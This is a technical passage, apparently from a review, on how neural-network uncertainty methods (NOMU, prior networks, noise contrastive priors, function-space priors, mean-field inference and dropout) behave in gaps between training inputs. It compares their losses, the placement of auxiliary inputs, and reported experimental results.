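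The experiments in *NOMU* leave some margin of this kind. Eight training inputs drawn at random between −1 and 1 leave an average of 0.22 empty at each end of the domain, and Heiss and colleagues extend the auxiliary grid to ±1.1 for some of their plots. In a two-dimensional example, NOMU's uncertainty was higher just inside the edge of the box than in an area surrounded by training inputs, although the nearest training input was about equally far away. The beam model predicts the same order, with three times as much raw uncertainty at the edge of the box as in the middle of a gap when both are equally far from the nearest training input.

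### Where should the auxiliary inputs lie?

For the out-of-sample term, Heiss and colleagues recommend a distribution "similar to the data generating process". In their experiments, however, they draw auxiliary inputs uniformly from the box, even when the training inputs are not uniform, because, they explain, the region where real data lie is often unknown in practice. They don't test the two choices against each other, but the loss implies that the choices differ most in a hole in the support.

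The instrument with two operating modes produces inputs within 0.1 of −1 or 1. If the auxiliary inputs follow the same distribution, they fall in the sampling gaps within each mode but never between −0.9 and 0.9, so the out-of-sample term has no direct effect there. As more training inputs arrive, r approaches zero within both modes, and nothing in the loss makes it rise between them. Uniform auxiliary inputs between −1.1 and 1.1 cover both kinds of gap, and about 82% of them fall between the modes.

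In *NOMU*, Heiss and colleagues prove that the worst-case upper bound from the previous section can be computed with a single optimisation instead of a separate one for every input. The theorem assumes that, for any two functions in the class that fit the data, the class contains a third that also fits and is at least as high as both everywhere. The optimisation takes each fitting function's height r above the prediction, applies any continuous, strictly increasing function to it, and finds the fitting function for which the average of the result is largest. If that function were below the bound somewhere, combining it with a function that is higher there would raise the average, so it could not have been the maximiser. NOMU's out-of-sample term is this average with its sign reversed, using the increasing function −exp(−c · r).

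The average can weight the inputs in any way, as long as every region of the domain gets some weight. In the earlier example with limited slopes, suppose L = 1 and the outputs at −1 and 1 are zero. The function with the largest average height is then the upper bound, a tent that reaches height 1 at input 0. It is still the tent if twice as many auxiliary inputs are drawn on the left as on the right. But if none fall between −0.5 and 0.5, the average determines the function only outside that stretch. Inside, the function can take any shape that stays within the slope limit and has height 0.5 at both ends, so its height at 0 can be anything from 0 to 1.

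Neural networks often don't meet the theorem's condition, because raising the curve in one place may use weights that the network needs elsewhere. The density of auxiliary inputs then matters even where it isn't zero, since regions with more of them have more influence on how the network trades off one place against another.

The best argument for uniform sampling comes from earlier work on ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement measures model uncertainty. The members of a small ensemble can agree by chance where there are no data. To address this, *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a loss that rewards variance in the members' predictions at auxiliary inputs drawn uniformly from the whole bounded input space.

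To justify that choice, they measure the mismatch between the auxiliary distribution and the target distribution, which describes the inputs people will use the model on. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of target probability to auxiliary probability, averaged over the target distribution. With N possible inputs and a uniform auxiliary distribution, the mismatch is at most log N, reached when the target distribution puts all its probability on one input. Any other auxiliary distribution gives some input a probability below 1/N, so the mismatch exceeds log N when the target distribution puts all its probability on that input. If the auxiliary distribution gives a hole zero probability, the mismatch can be infinite.

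This is a worst-case argument, so it is strongest when nothing is known about the target distribution. If the model will only receive inputs from the process that produced the training data, it will never receive one from a hole, and the recommendation in *NOMU* is sensible. The recommendation may also work when labels are missing for a systematic reason. Suppose a factory records the settings of all its machines but measures the yield only at low and high temperatures. Auxiliary inputs drawn from the full record then cover the middle temperatures, unlike those drawn from the labelled examples. "The data generating process" should therefore mean the process that produces the inputs the model will receive, which may be broader than the one that produced the labelled examples.

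Jain and colleagues try other ways to place or weight the auxiliary inputs. One version rewards disagreement only at the training inputs, though they warn that this may not control the ensemble elsewhere. Another weights each auxiliary input by its summed squared distance to its five nearest neighbours in the current batch of training data. This gives more weight to wide gaps and the outer parts of the box, and less to narrow gaps. A third version moves each auxiliary input a step in the direction where the members disagree less, to find places where the ensemble is overconfident.

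Rewarding variance among an ensemble's predictions has a weakness that NOMU's exponential term avoids. The derivative of the variance with respect to one member's prediction is proportional to that member's distance from the average, so the reward pushes members apart only weakly where they nearly agree, and not at all where they agree exactly. Auxiliary inputs in a gap therefore do little to correct an ensemble whose members agree there by chance, unless the members' random starting weights and the rest of training separate them. NOMU's term pushes uncertainty up most strongly when it is zero.

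The number of auxiliary inputs matters mostly in narrow gaps. In one example from *NOMU*, two training inputs lie at about −0.77 and −0.73. With a fixed grid of 16 auxiliary inputs, none fell between them and the uncertainty there vanished, but with 1,024 auxiliary inputs it did not. Drawing new random inputs at each training step reduces this risk. The gap takes up about 2% of the domain, so 16 random inputs miss it in 72% of steps, but over 1,024 steps about 300 inputs would land in it.

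### Performance on synthetic functions

Heiss and colleagues tested the method on 200 functions generated from a large network with random Gaussian weights. Each method received eight noiseless training examples per input dimension, at uniformly random inputs. The score was the average negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that a method assigns to the true output. Lower scores are better. Wrong predictions with narrow intervals raise the score, and so do needlessly wide intervals. For each dimension, each method used the calibration constant that gave it the best average score.

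The comparison included deep ensembles and MC dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network. In an appendix, the researchers added a control that used NOMU's predictions but assigned the same uncertainty to every input.

| Method | 1 input variable | 2 input variables | 5 input variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMU | −1.65 | −1.16 | −0.37 |
| Gaussian process | −1.08 | −0.52 | −0.33 |
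| Deep ensembles | −0.38 | −0.77 | −0.13 |
| MC dropout | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| NOMU's predictions, constant uncertainty | −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.33 |

In one dimension, NOMU's lead of 0.57 over the Gaussian process means it assigned the true output about 1.8 times the density, as a geometric average. The control is more informative about the loss because its predictions are identical to NOMU's, so the difference of 0.79 comes entirely from varying the uncertainty between inputs. With five variables, that difference shrinks to 0.04.

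Heiss and colleagues also prove that, as the number of test functions grows, this score approaches a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact Bayesian posterior. A lower score therefore means that the uncertainty is closer to that of a Bayesian whose prior matches the random networks, rather than just that the intervals look plausible. The result is specific to this prior. On ten standard one-dimensional test functions, including a step, a cubic and several sine curves, NOMU's advantage nearly disappeared. Its median score was −1.76, against −1.75 for deep ensembles and −1.74 for the Gaussian process. On eleven two-dimensional functions, the Gaussian process did better, with −1.07 against NOMU's −0.99.

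The two experiments also calibrated uncertainty differently. On the standard functions, each run could use its own best calibration constant, so a method wasn't penalized if its uncertainty had the right shape but the wrong overall size. On the random functions, one constant applied to all the functions. Deep ensembles may have done relatively worse on the random functions partly because how much their members disagreed varied between runs, although the functions themselves also differed.

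The training inputs in the one-dimensional random-function test came from a uniform distribution over the whole domain, so every gap was a sampling gap. On average, about two ninths of the test inputs lay outside the data range but inside the domain. The test is therefore good evidence about sampling gaps and areas just outside the data range, but not about holes in the training distribution.

### Five missing intervals

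An experiment on a series of reconstructed solar irradiance, the power of sunlight reaching the Earth per unit area, comes closer to testing holes. Heiss and colleagues divided the series into 194 training points and 197 test points, and removed all training points from five intervals. This left holes in the distribution of the remaining training inputs, as deleting the middle third does in the gap splits. NOMU's uncertainty rose in the large gaps and nearly vanished where training points were dense.

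NOMU had the best negative log-likelihood, −1.44, ahead of deep ensembles at −1.28, the Gaussian process at −1.24 and MC dropout at −1.11. MC dropout did slightly better than NOMU, 0.30 against 0.32 (lower is better), on a measure that compares the width of the prediction intervals with their coverage, the share of test outputs they contain. These figures come from one run on one series. They also don't isolate performance in the five gaps, because some test points lie outside them.

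The auxiliary inputs covered the entire time range. If they had followed the distribution of the training points, none would have fallen in the five intervals, and the out-of-sample term would not have acted there directly.

### Noise and hand-set parameters

NOMU's basic loss is for scarce data with little noise, where the uncertainty at a training input should be close to zero. When outputs are noisy, a single measurement leaves considerable uncertainty about the function. Heiss and colleagues set the training penalty to 10⁷ times the weight penalty, and suggest a smaller ratio for data with some noise, so that uncertainty remains at the training inputs. For larger noise, they outline a version that adds a third output for the noise level and divides the squared error and the training penalty by twice the noise variance. They recommend training the prediction and the noise level first,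 then freezing both and training the uncertainty network.

The cell example suggests that this doesn't fully solve the problem. With many training inputs in a cell, the best r is roughly 0.15/n, whereas the standard deviation of an average of n noisy measurements falls only as 1/√n. Going from 10 to 1,000 training inputs should reduce the uncertainty by a factor of 10, but the loss reduces r by a factor of about 70. Dividing the training penalty by a fixed noise variance changes the size of r but not how fast it falls with n. A calibration constant can correct only the overall size of r, not the ratio between its values in a sparse cell and a dense one.

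The user also has to set several parameters of the loss. Performance on the random functions was fairly stable when these changed. Varying the number of auxiliary inputs from a quarter to four times the usual number made almost no difference. But raising c from 30 to 90 worsened the score with one variable from −1.65 to −1.11, about level with the Gaussian process. Lowering the floor from 0.1, the value used in this test, to 0.01 improved the score with one variable to −1.83 but worsened the score with five from −0.37 to −0.21.

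Heiss and colleagues changed A from 0.1 to 0.01 and B from 0.01 to 0.1 for the gap splits of Foong and colleagues, because those tests measure uncertainty only in the gap. In the cell example, the same change raises r from 0.042 to 0.15 for a cell with one training input. The loss fixes the general pattern of uncertainty, but the user's settings strongly affect its size.

### A later version for auctions

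Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment*, adapt the loss to auctions in which bidders value bundles of items. There are too many bundles to ask about each one, so the auctioneer estimates each bidder's values from a limited number of answers. Extra items never lower a bundle's value, and the empty bundle is worth nothing. Once a bidder has stated the value of the full bundle, every other bundle's value must lie between zero and that value, so this problem has no far inputs and all the uncertainty is in gaps.

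The network outputs an upper bound directly, instead of a standard deviation. For each bundle, the known answers and the rule about extra items imply a highest possible value. The new loss pushes the upper bound up towards this limit, and penalises it for exceeding the limit or falling below the prediction. Weissteiner and colleagues don't use the limit itself as the bound, because it often jumps when one item is added to a bundle whose value is known, and then stays flat. An auctioneer who relied on it would keep asking about bundles that differ by one item from earlier ones. Regularisation makes the bound smoother and more useful for exploring.

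A real bundle either contains an item or doesn't, so each coordinate is 0 or 1. Weissteiner and colleagues draw auxiliary inputs uniformly from the whole cube, where coordinates range from 0 to 1 and almost every point includes fractions of items. The out-of-sample term therefore affects real bundles only indirectly, through how the network generalizes from the interior of the cube to its corners.

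They also replaced hand-set parameters with a random search over 500 configurations for each type of bidder, scored partly on held-out bundles. In three simulated spectrum auctions, the method lost 0.39%, 0.06% and 7.77% of the greatest achievable total value, compared with 0.70%, 0.23% and 8.16% for an earlier method that used the same type of network but no explicit uncertainty. Only the improvement from 0.23% to 0.06% was statistically significant at the 1% level.

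## Which losses target inputs far from the data instead?

NOMU draws its auxiliary inputs from the range of the data, so its loss encourages uncertainty in the gaps between training inputs. Other methods also add a loss term that needs no labels, but place the auxiliary inputs elsewhere. They were mostly designed to stop networks from being confident about inputs unlike anything in the training set. Their effect on uncertainty in a gap depends on exactly where the auxiliary inputs fall and how the network interpolates.

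### Regression prior networks

*Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) trains a single network to behave like an ensemble. For each input, the network outputs a prediction f̂, an estimate of the data noise and a number κ that works like a count of observations. The variance of the function's value is the noise variance divided by κ. At κ = 100, this is the same as the variance of an average of 100 independent measurements.

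To keep the formulas short, suppose the noise variance σ² is known. At each auxiliary input, the out-of-distribution term is then

κ₀(f̂ − m₀)²/(2σ²) + ½(κ₀/κ − ln(κ₀/κ) − 1).

The term is smallest when f̂ equals m₀, the average of all training outputs, and κ equals κ₀, a small number (0.01 in the synthetic experiment). This pulls the network towards a flat prior, where it predicts the average with about as much confidence as a hundredth of a measurement would justify. In the full model, which also learns the noise, the same settings correspond to a standard deviation about 140 times that of the training outputs.

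At each training input, the in-sample term adds to this expression

β · ((f̂ − y)²/(2σ²) + 1/(2κ)).

With β = 100, each training example counts as 100 observations, and the best κ rises to 100.01.

If the network could choose κ freely at every input, the best value would be

κ = κ₀ + β · a/(a + γb),

where a is the density of training inputs there, b is the density of auxiliary inputs and γ is the weight of the out-of-distribution term.

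| What falls at an input (β = 100, γ = 0.5) | Best κ | Standard deviation of the function's value |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs only | 100.01 | 0.10σ |
| Both, equally dense | 66.7 | 0.12σ |
| Auxiliary inputs only | 0.01 | 10σ |
| Neither | any value | any value |

The sample size does not appear in the formula. The standard deviation at the data stays at a tenth of the noise whether there are 20 training inputs or 20,000, unless the user changes β. The loss therefore makes uncertainty depend on where the data are but not on how many there are, so it fails the requirement that uncertainty vanish as data accumulate.

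The last row of the table matters most for gaps. In the synthetic experiment, Malinin and colleagues draw 2,048 training inputs between −10 and 10 and 512 auxiliary inputs between −25 and −20 or between 20 and 25. If we removed the training inputs between −3 and 3, no loss term would act there. κ would be about 100 on both sides of the gap, and the simplest curve that joins the two sides is flat, so the network would probably be as confident in the gap as at the data. No term acts between 10 and 20 either, but κ has to fall from 100 to 0.01 there, so the uncertainty rises.

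Heiss and colleagues cite this experiment when they write that prior networks use auxiliary inputs only far from the training data, well outside the data's convex hull. The original paper supports this description. Its main text gives the left interval as −25 to 20, which would cover all the data, but the appendix gives −25 to −20.

The claim does not hold for the experiments on tabular data. In these, Malinin and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the training inputs, then draw the auxiliary inputs from a distribution with the same centre and three times the covariance. If the training inputs really are normal, the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them also contains about 47% of the auxiliary inputs for a power-plant dataset with four features, and some of those will land in gaps. For a music dataset with 90 features, the ellipsoid contains fewer than one in a million auxiliary inputs,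 because distances from the centre vary much less, relative to their size, when there are many features.

This may help explain the results. The prior network usually did worse than an ensemble at recognising inputs from other datasets, but did best on the music data, where the auxiliary inputs were almost completely separate from the training inputs. Malinin and colleagues suspect only that the auxiliary inputs suited that dataset better.

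To estimate depth from photographs, they train one network on indoor scenes (NYU) with outdoor road scenes (KITTI) as the auxiliary inputs, and another with the datasets swapped. They then score each network by how often it is more uncertain about an unfamiliar photograph than about a familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. On bedroom photographs, the network trained on roads scored 1.0, but the network trained on indoor scenes scored 0.20. On photographs of churches, the indoor network scored 0.003. It had learned to be uncertain about roads, but this did not carry over to bedrooms or churches.

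### The trouble with precision

Adding auxiliary inputs in the gaps might not be enough to fix a prior network. κ measures precision, the inverse of variance. Heiss and colleagues argue that when the data have little noise, a regularised network can hardly learn the precision that a gap requires, because precision must be enormous at each training input and small in between. With no noise, it must be infinite at the training inputs.

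Suppose the standard deviation should be 0.001 at inputs −1 and 1, and 0.5 at input 0. The corresponding precisions are 1,000,000 and 4. Between −1 and 0, the standard deviation has to rise by about 0.5, while the precision has to fall by almost a million, a steep change that regularisation discourages.

Smoothing errors also tend towards overconfidence. Halfway between 0 and 1, a straight line through the two standard deviations gives 0.25, while one through the two precisions gives about 500,000, or a standard deviation of 0.0014. Even at 0.01, next to the middle of the gap, the line through the precisions gives a standard deviation of only 0.01. A network that outputs the logarithm of the precision does better, giving 0.022 at the halfway point, but this is still far below 0.25.

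NOMU avoids this by outputting the uncertainty itself, which stays finite. The objection is weaker for noisy data. In the synthetic experiment on prior networks, κ only has to reach 100, and the training inputs are so dense that κ never has to decrease between them.

### Noise around the training inputs

In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) create extra inputs by adding random noise to the training inputs. At each noisy input, the loss pulls the network's distribution for the function's value towards a wide normal distribution centred on the original training example's output. Centring it there lets the loss raise uncertainty without pulling predictions towards a global average.

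They can't sample the whole space outside the training distribution, so they hypothesise that raising uncertainty near the boundary of the data is enough and that the effect spreads outwards. Their stated aim is to improve uncertainty in extrapolation, but the noise goes in every direction, so some of it lands in gaps between training inputs.

If we add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the same training inputs at −1 and 1, the middle of the gap is two standard deviations from either input.

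| Standard deviation of the noise | Distance to the middle, in standard deviations | Auxiliary inputs within 0.1 of 0 (gap) | Within 0.1 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.015% | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a batch of 128 auxiliary inputs would include about three within 0.1 of the middle of the gap. At 0.25, about 50 batches would be needed to get one. The density in the middle is greatest when the standard deviation is half the width of the gap, since wider noise scatters more inputs beyond the data. For most of these standard deviations, twice as many auxiliary inputs land near the middle of the gap as near the input 2, because they come from both sides. A method meant for extrapolation thus has a stronger effect in the gap than at an equally distant input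 outside the data.

Noise that doesn't reach the middle of the gap may still be enough to make a network uncertain there. It raises uncertainty just inside both edges, and a network that interpolates smoothly between them should remain uncertain in the middle. The spreading hypothesis therefore seems more likely to hold in a gap than outside the data, where the noise raises uncertainty on only one side. Prior networks with distant auxiliary inputs are confident at both edges of the gap, so smooth interpolation should make them confident in the middle too.

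In Hafner and colleagues' one-dimensional experiment, the model can request training data only in two separate bands, and it is tested both in the gap between them and in the regions beyond them. Adding the noise term to a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, improved both its predictions and its uncertainty on these test inputs. The scores combine all of these regions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the gap. The noise in this experiment is Normal(0, 0.5). In the notation of the paper's equations, 0.5 is the variance, so the standard deviation is about 0.71.

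Performance was consistently good once the variance reached 0.3, a standard deviation of about 0.55. We would expect such a minimum if the noise has to reach well into the gap, though Hafner and colleagues don't test that explanation. With plentiful data, the term made no difference to the uncertainty score. On 700,000 flight-delay records, the Bayesian network's average negative log-likelihood was 4.38 with and without it.

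### Context points in function-space methods

The losses for prior networks and noise contrastive priors use the same wide target distribution at every auxiliary input. They don't specify how the function's values at different inputs are related, which determines the uncertainty in a gap under a Gaussian process. Function-space methods specify this relationship by placing a prior, often a Gaussian process, directly on the network's outputs and penalising the network for departing from it.

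A computer can apply this penalty only at finitely many inputs. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) calls them a measurement set, and other papers call them context points. They serve as auxiliary inputs, but the target uncertainty at each one depends on the kernel. For training inputs at −1 and 1, the exact variance at 0 was 0.35 with a length scale of 1, and 0.002 with a length scale of 4. A function-space method can target either value, while a flat prior would make the target uncertainty high in both cases.

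To get these values, the set has to include the training inputs as well as the gap. If the method compares the network's distribution with the prior only at 0, the penalty is smallest at the full prior variance of 1, as if there were no data nearby. If it compares the joint distributions at −1, 0 and 1, the prior's correlations carry information from the training inputs into the gap, and the best variance at 0 is 0.35. If it compares them only at −1 and 1, the penalty does not depend on the variance at 0.

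Recommendations for choosing context points mostly concern where people will use the model. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) recommends covering all plausible inputs at deployment. It lists uniform sampling from a bounded region, the training inputs and other datasets as common choices. Of these, only the training inputs are certain to exclude the gaps between training inputs.

*laplax* (2025), a software library for such methods, draws a small new set of context points at each training step, because each step requires solving a system of equations whose size is the number of points. After training, it computes the uncertainty once, using many more points. The paper also mentions using the current batch of training inputs as the context points, which saves work but means that only the computation after training covers the gaps between training inputs.

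In image experiments, *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) compares random measurement points with points taken from KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. Using the KMNIST images greatly improved one method's detection of foreign inputs, while accuracy and calibration on familiar inputs stayed about the same. A developer who checks only these usual scores would therefore not notice badly placed measurement points.

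Newer methods still require a choice of inputs. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025), which trains one model to estimate the variance of an ensemble, adds unlabelled inputs from the region of interest to improve its estimates there. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies its prior at a fixed set of points. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (October 2026) still lists the placement of such points among the extra decisions that function-space approximations require.

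### Guarantees far from the data

The interest in far inputs has a theoretical basis in classification. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that almost any ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. A ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the logits change linearly along the ray, so the probability of one class tends to 1. The proof requires an unbounded input space, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

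A distribution over the weights limits this confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, study classifiers with two labels and approximate the probability by applying the logistic function to

z = f/√(1 + πv/8),

where f is the average logit and v is its variance. Far out, f grows like the distance and v like its square, so z levels off. This works even if only the last layer has uncertain weights.

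Both theorems concern a limit at infinity, but a point in a gap is always a finite distance from the data on either side. A small example shows how little the second theorem implies about gaps. Let the last layer have three features: a constant 1, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1). Their weights average 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.25. Far out in either direction, the confidence levels off at 83%, as the theorem implies. Between −1 and 1, only the constant feature is active, so the confidence is 98% throughout, including at the edges, and moving the edges further apart would not change this.

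Raising the prior variance of the weights lowers confidence far from the data, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also makes the network underconfident at and near the training inputs. Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), avoids this trade-off by adding a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. Far from the data, z then tends to zero and the probability to 50%, while predictive performance near the data stays the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that dominates the others far from the data, but this guarantee again doesn't cover the gaps between training inputs.

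One result in Hein and colleagues does cover gaps. It applies to radial basis function networks, in which each training input contributes a bump that fades with distance. If an input is far enough from its nearest training input, all classes must have nearly equal probability, whether or not the input lies between training inputs. With two classes, bumps of the form exp(−d²), where d is distance, and weights whose differences between the classes add up to 10, the probabilities stay between 45% and 55% at distances of 2.2 or more, which includes the middle of any gap wider than 4.4. This holds even when all the training inputs around the gap have the same label, in which case such caution may be unnecessary.

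### Why aim far away at all?

For many users, the main danger is an input that should never have reached the model. Hein and colleagues give the example of a medical system that should pass an unfamiliar case to a doctor. These users still want the model to interpolate between training inputs. Almost every new input falls in such a gap in some sense, so a model that rejected all of them would be of little use.

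Outlier inputs are also easy to obtain, because nobody has to find the gaps in the training data first. Hein and colleagues train image classifiers to be unsure about noise. They make half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from random pixels, then blur them. This training reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, with little effect on the original task. However, as the depth experiments showed, a convenient outlier dataset may not represent the outliers that matter.

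Auxiliary inputs that fall among the data can also do harm. Hein and colleagues assume that their noise almost never resembles a real image, and their loss relies on this assumption. The loss combines the usual classification loss with a penalty on the logarithm of the highest class probability at auxiliary inputs. Suppose there are two labels, the two terms have equal weight and the correct label at an input is certain. A flexible network then minimises the loss by giving that label a probability of 100% where training inputs are denser than auxiliary inputs, and 50% where they are sparser. In the earlier example of heated components that fail on both sides of a gap, auxiliary inputs at 120 °C would push the predicted probability of failure there to 50%, although failure is certain.

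A regression prior network has a similar problem. If the outputs on both sides of a gap are about 5 but the average of all training outputs is 2, auxiliary inputs in the gap pull the prediction from 5 towards 2. Heiss and colleagues object that successful networks have never needed such a pull, and NOMU does not apply one. Noise contrastive priors use the output of a nearby training example instead of the average. A designer can therefore raise uncertainty in gaps without damaging predictions by choosing a different loss.

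Avoiding it doesn't prevent needlessly wide intervals where the function is smooth and the network already interpolates well. Someone who trusts the interpolation and worries mainly about inputs far from the data has good reason to use an out-of-distribution term alone. That choice is much harder to defend when the uncertainty estimates will be used to choose where to measure next, because if the network is confidently wrong in a gap, no one will take the measurement that would reveal the error.

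## Do common neural network methods become uncertain in gaps?

The most widely used methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty have no loss term that acts in a gap, so their uncertainty there depends on the network, its prior and the approximations that make the computation feasible. Some of these methods become more uncertain between clusters of data, but two popular ones, mean-field variational inference and dropout, mostly don't. For networks with one hidden layer, there is a proof that these two approximations prevent any large rise in uncertainty between clusters.

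### Approximating a Bayesian neural network

The prior of a Bayesian neural network is usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. Every setting of the weights gives a function, so this is also a prior over functions. The updated distribution, called the posterior, has no closed form, so people use approximations:

- *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* runs a long simulation that draws settings of the weights from the posterior itself. It is slow, but researchers use it as a reference for the other methods.
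- *Variational inference* starts with a family of simple distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. In the *mean-field* version, each weight has its own normal distribution, independent of all the others. The *full-covariance* version allows correlations, but the number of correlations grows with the square of the number of weights.
- The *Laplace approximation* trains the network in the ordinary way and then places a normal distribution around the trained weights. This distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would spoil the fit and wide in other directions. The *linearised* version also treats the output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values.

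Under linearised Laplace, the uncertainty has a simple formula:

variance at x = g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x).

Here g(x) lists how much the output at x changes when each weight changes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. The training data reduce the variance of the combinations of weights that affect the training outputs. The output at an input in a gap keeps a high variance if it depends on other combinations of weights.

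### Two clusters on a sine curve

In 2019, Foong, Li and colleagues took noisy samples from a sine curve at two separate clusters of inputs. They modelled the data using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and the smooth tanh activation. They fixed the noise level at its true value, 0.1, and compared four approximations.

Mean-field variational inference gave error bars about as wide between the clusters as at the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, linearised Laplace and full-covariance variational inference all gave wider error bars between the clusters, although those from full-covariance variational inference were slightly too wide at the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used the same kind of network and prior as mean-field variational inference, so the missing uncertainty must come from the mean-field approximation rather than the model.

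With ReLU units, the uncertainty from linearised Laplace jumped from one input to the next because the slope of a ReLU is discontinuous. Without the linearisation, the Laplace approximation fitted the sine data so badly that its error bars would have filled the plot.

Mean-field inference struggles because a function can vary in the gap and still fit the data only if its weights change together. Consider a function with a single ReLU unit,

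f(x) = w · max(0, x − k),

which is zero up to a kink at k and then rises with slope w. Suppose the data require a value of 0 at −1 and a value of 1 at 1. Any kink from −1 to just below 1 works, as long as w = 1/(1 − k). With k = −1, the slope is 0.5 and the value at 0 is 0.5. With k = 0, the slope is 1 and the value at 0 is 0. The data therefore leave real uncertainty at 0.

Independent distributions for k and w can't represent this. If both kinks and both slopes are plausible, a random draw may combine the kink at −1 with a slope of 1, which gives a value of 2 at input 1. The approximation must either allow such errors at the data points or make k and w nearly certain, which removes the uncertainty in the gap. Foong, Li and colleagues make the same argument with a network of two ReLU units. They add that, in practice, mean-field inference tends to switch off surplus hidden units, which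 minimizes the number of weights that need precise values.

### Why the variance is convex

For ReLU networks, part of this failure has an exact form. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(0, aᵢ(x)) + b,

where each aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input. Suppose the first-layer weights are fixed and the output weights wᵢ and the bias b are random and independent. Variances of independent terms add up, so

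variance of f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b).

As x moves along a line, each squared term is zero on one side of the unit's kink and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. Multiplying convex curves by non-negative numbers and adding them gives another convex curve, so the total variance is convex too. Inside a gap, it therefore can't exceed its value at the higher edge. The straight-line model's variance was also convex, but there it followed from exact inference.

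This result does not apply to correlated output weights, because correlation adds covariance terms to the sum, and these can be negative. Suppose three ReLU units have kinks at −1, 0 and 1 and output weights z, −2z and z, where z has variance 1. Together they form a tent-shaped function of random height that peaks at 0 and is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. If the weights keep their individual variances (1, 4 and 1) but become independent, the units no longer combine into a tent.

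| Output weights | Variance at −1 | At 0 (gap) | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 8 | 26 |

With independent weights, the data at 1 force the approximation to shrink the weight variances. If the output variance is below 0.01 at both −1 and 1, it is also below 0.01 at 0, whatever the variances of the individual weights.

Foong, Li and colleagues checked the role of correlation on the sine data. They trained the first layer of a ReLU network in the ordinary way and then treated only the output weights as random. The variance was convex with mean-field output weights, as predicted, but it rose between the clusters with exact Bayesian linear regression, which keeps the correlations.

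The derivation works for any activation whose square is convex, but not for units that respond only near one input. The square of a bump-shaped response is also bump-shaped, so variance can rise locally even with independent weights. Foong, Li and colleagues point to an earlier network with radial basis units where this apparently happened.

### The two theorems for one hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues proved theorems that extend the convexity argument to two common approximations. Both theorems apply to fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

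Theorem 2 covers Monte Carlo dropout, where each random draw switches off each hidden unit with probability p. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its output weight to zero, and each unit is switched off independently, so the formula above applies with Var(wᵢ) equal to p(1 − p)wᵢ². By the theorem, the variance is convex over the whole input space, provided that dropout doesn't also remove inputs. The variance on any line segment is therefore at most the larger of its values at the two ends.

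Theorem 1 covers mean-field normal distributions over all the weights. Random first-layer weights add a second source of variance, which is not convex, so the result is weaker. Take two inputs p and q, and an input r on the segment between them. If either

- the segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q, or
- the segment crosses a plane where one input variable is zero, at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q,

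then the variance at r is at most the variance at p plus the variance at q.

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both −1 and 1, it can therefore be at most 0.14 at 0. The exact posterior has no such limit.

The origin matters because, in the first layer, a random slope contributes a variance that grows with the square of the distance from the origin, so the input to each unit varies least at the origin. People usually shift their data so that the average input is zero, which often puts the origin in the middle of the data. Theorem 1 gives no bound for an off-centre gap, such as one between clusters at 2 and 4. However, Foong, Burt and colleagues placed pairs of clusters at random positions in five dimensions, where the theorem generally doesn't apply, and found that mean-field inference and dropout were still often more confident between the clusters than at them.

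These limits come from the families of distributions, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't remove them. Theorem 1 also holds for other methods that use independent normal weights, such as a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations.

Dropping out the inputs as well doesn't solve the problem. The variance no longer has to be convex, but at the origin it still can't exceed the highest variance among any set of points that surround it. If there is only one input variable, a network of any depth loses its input in a fraction p of the draws and then gives the same output everywhere. So if the standard deviation is below ε at two inputs, the average predictions there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p). With p = 0.05, a network that predicts 0 at one input and 1 at another must have a standard deviation of at least 0.08 at one of them, even if it was trained on thousands of noiseless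 examples of both.

### What a second hidden layer could do

In principle, networks with two hidden layers don't have these limits. By Theorem 3, for any continuous mean function g and any continuous, non-negative variance function h on a closed and bounded region, some ReLU network of this depth can approximate both at once, as closely as desired. This holds for mean-field distributions and for dropout that doesn't drop inputs.

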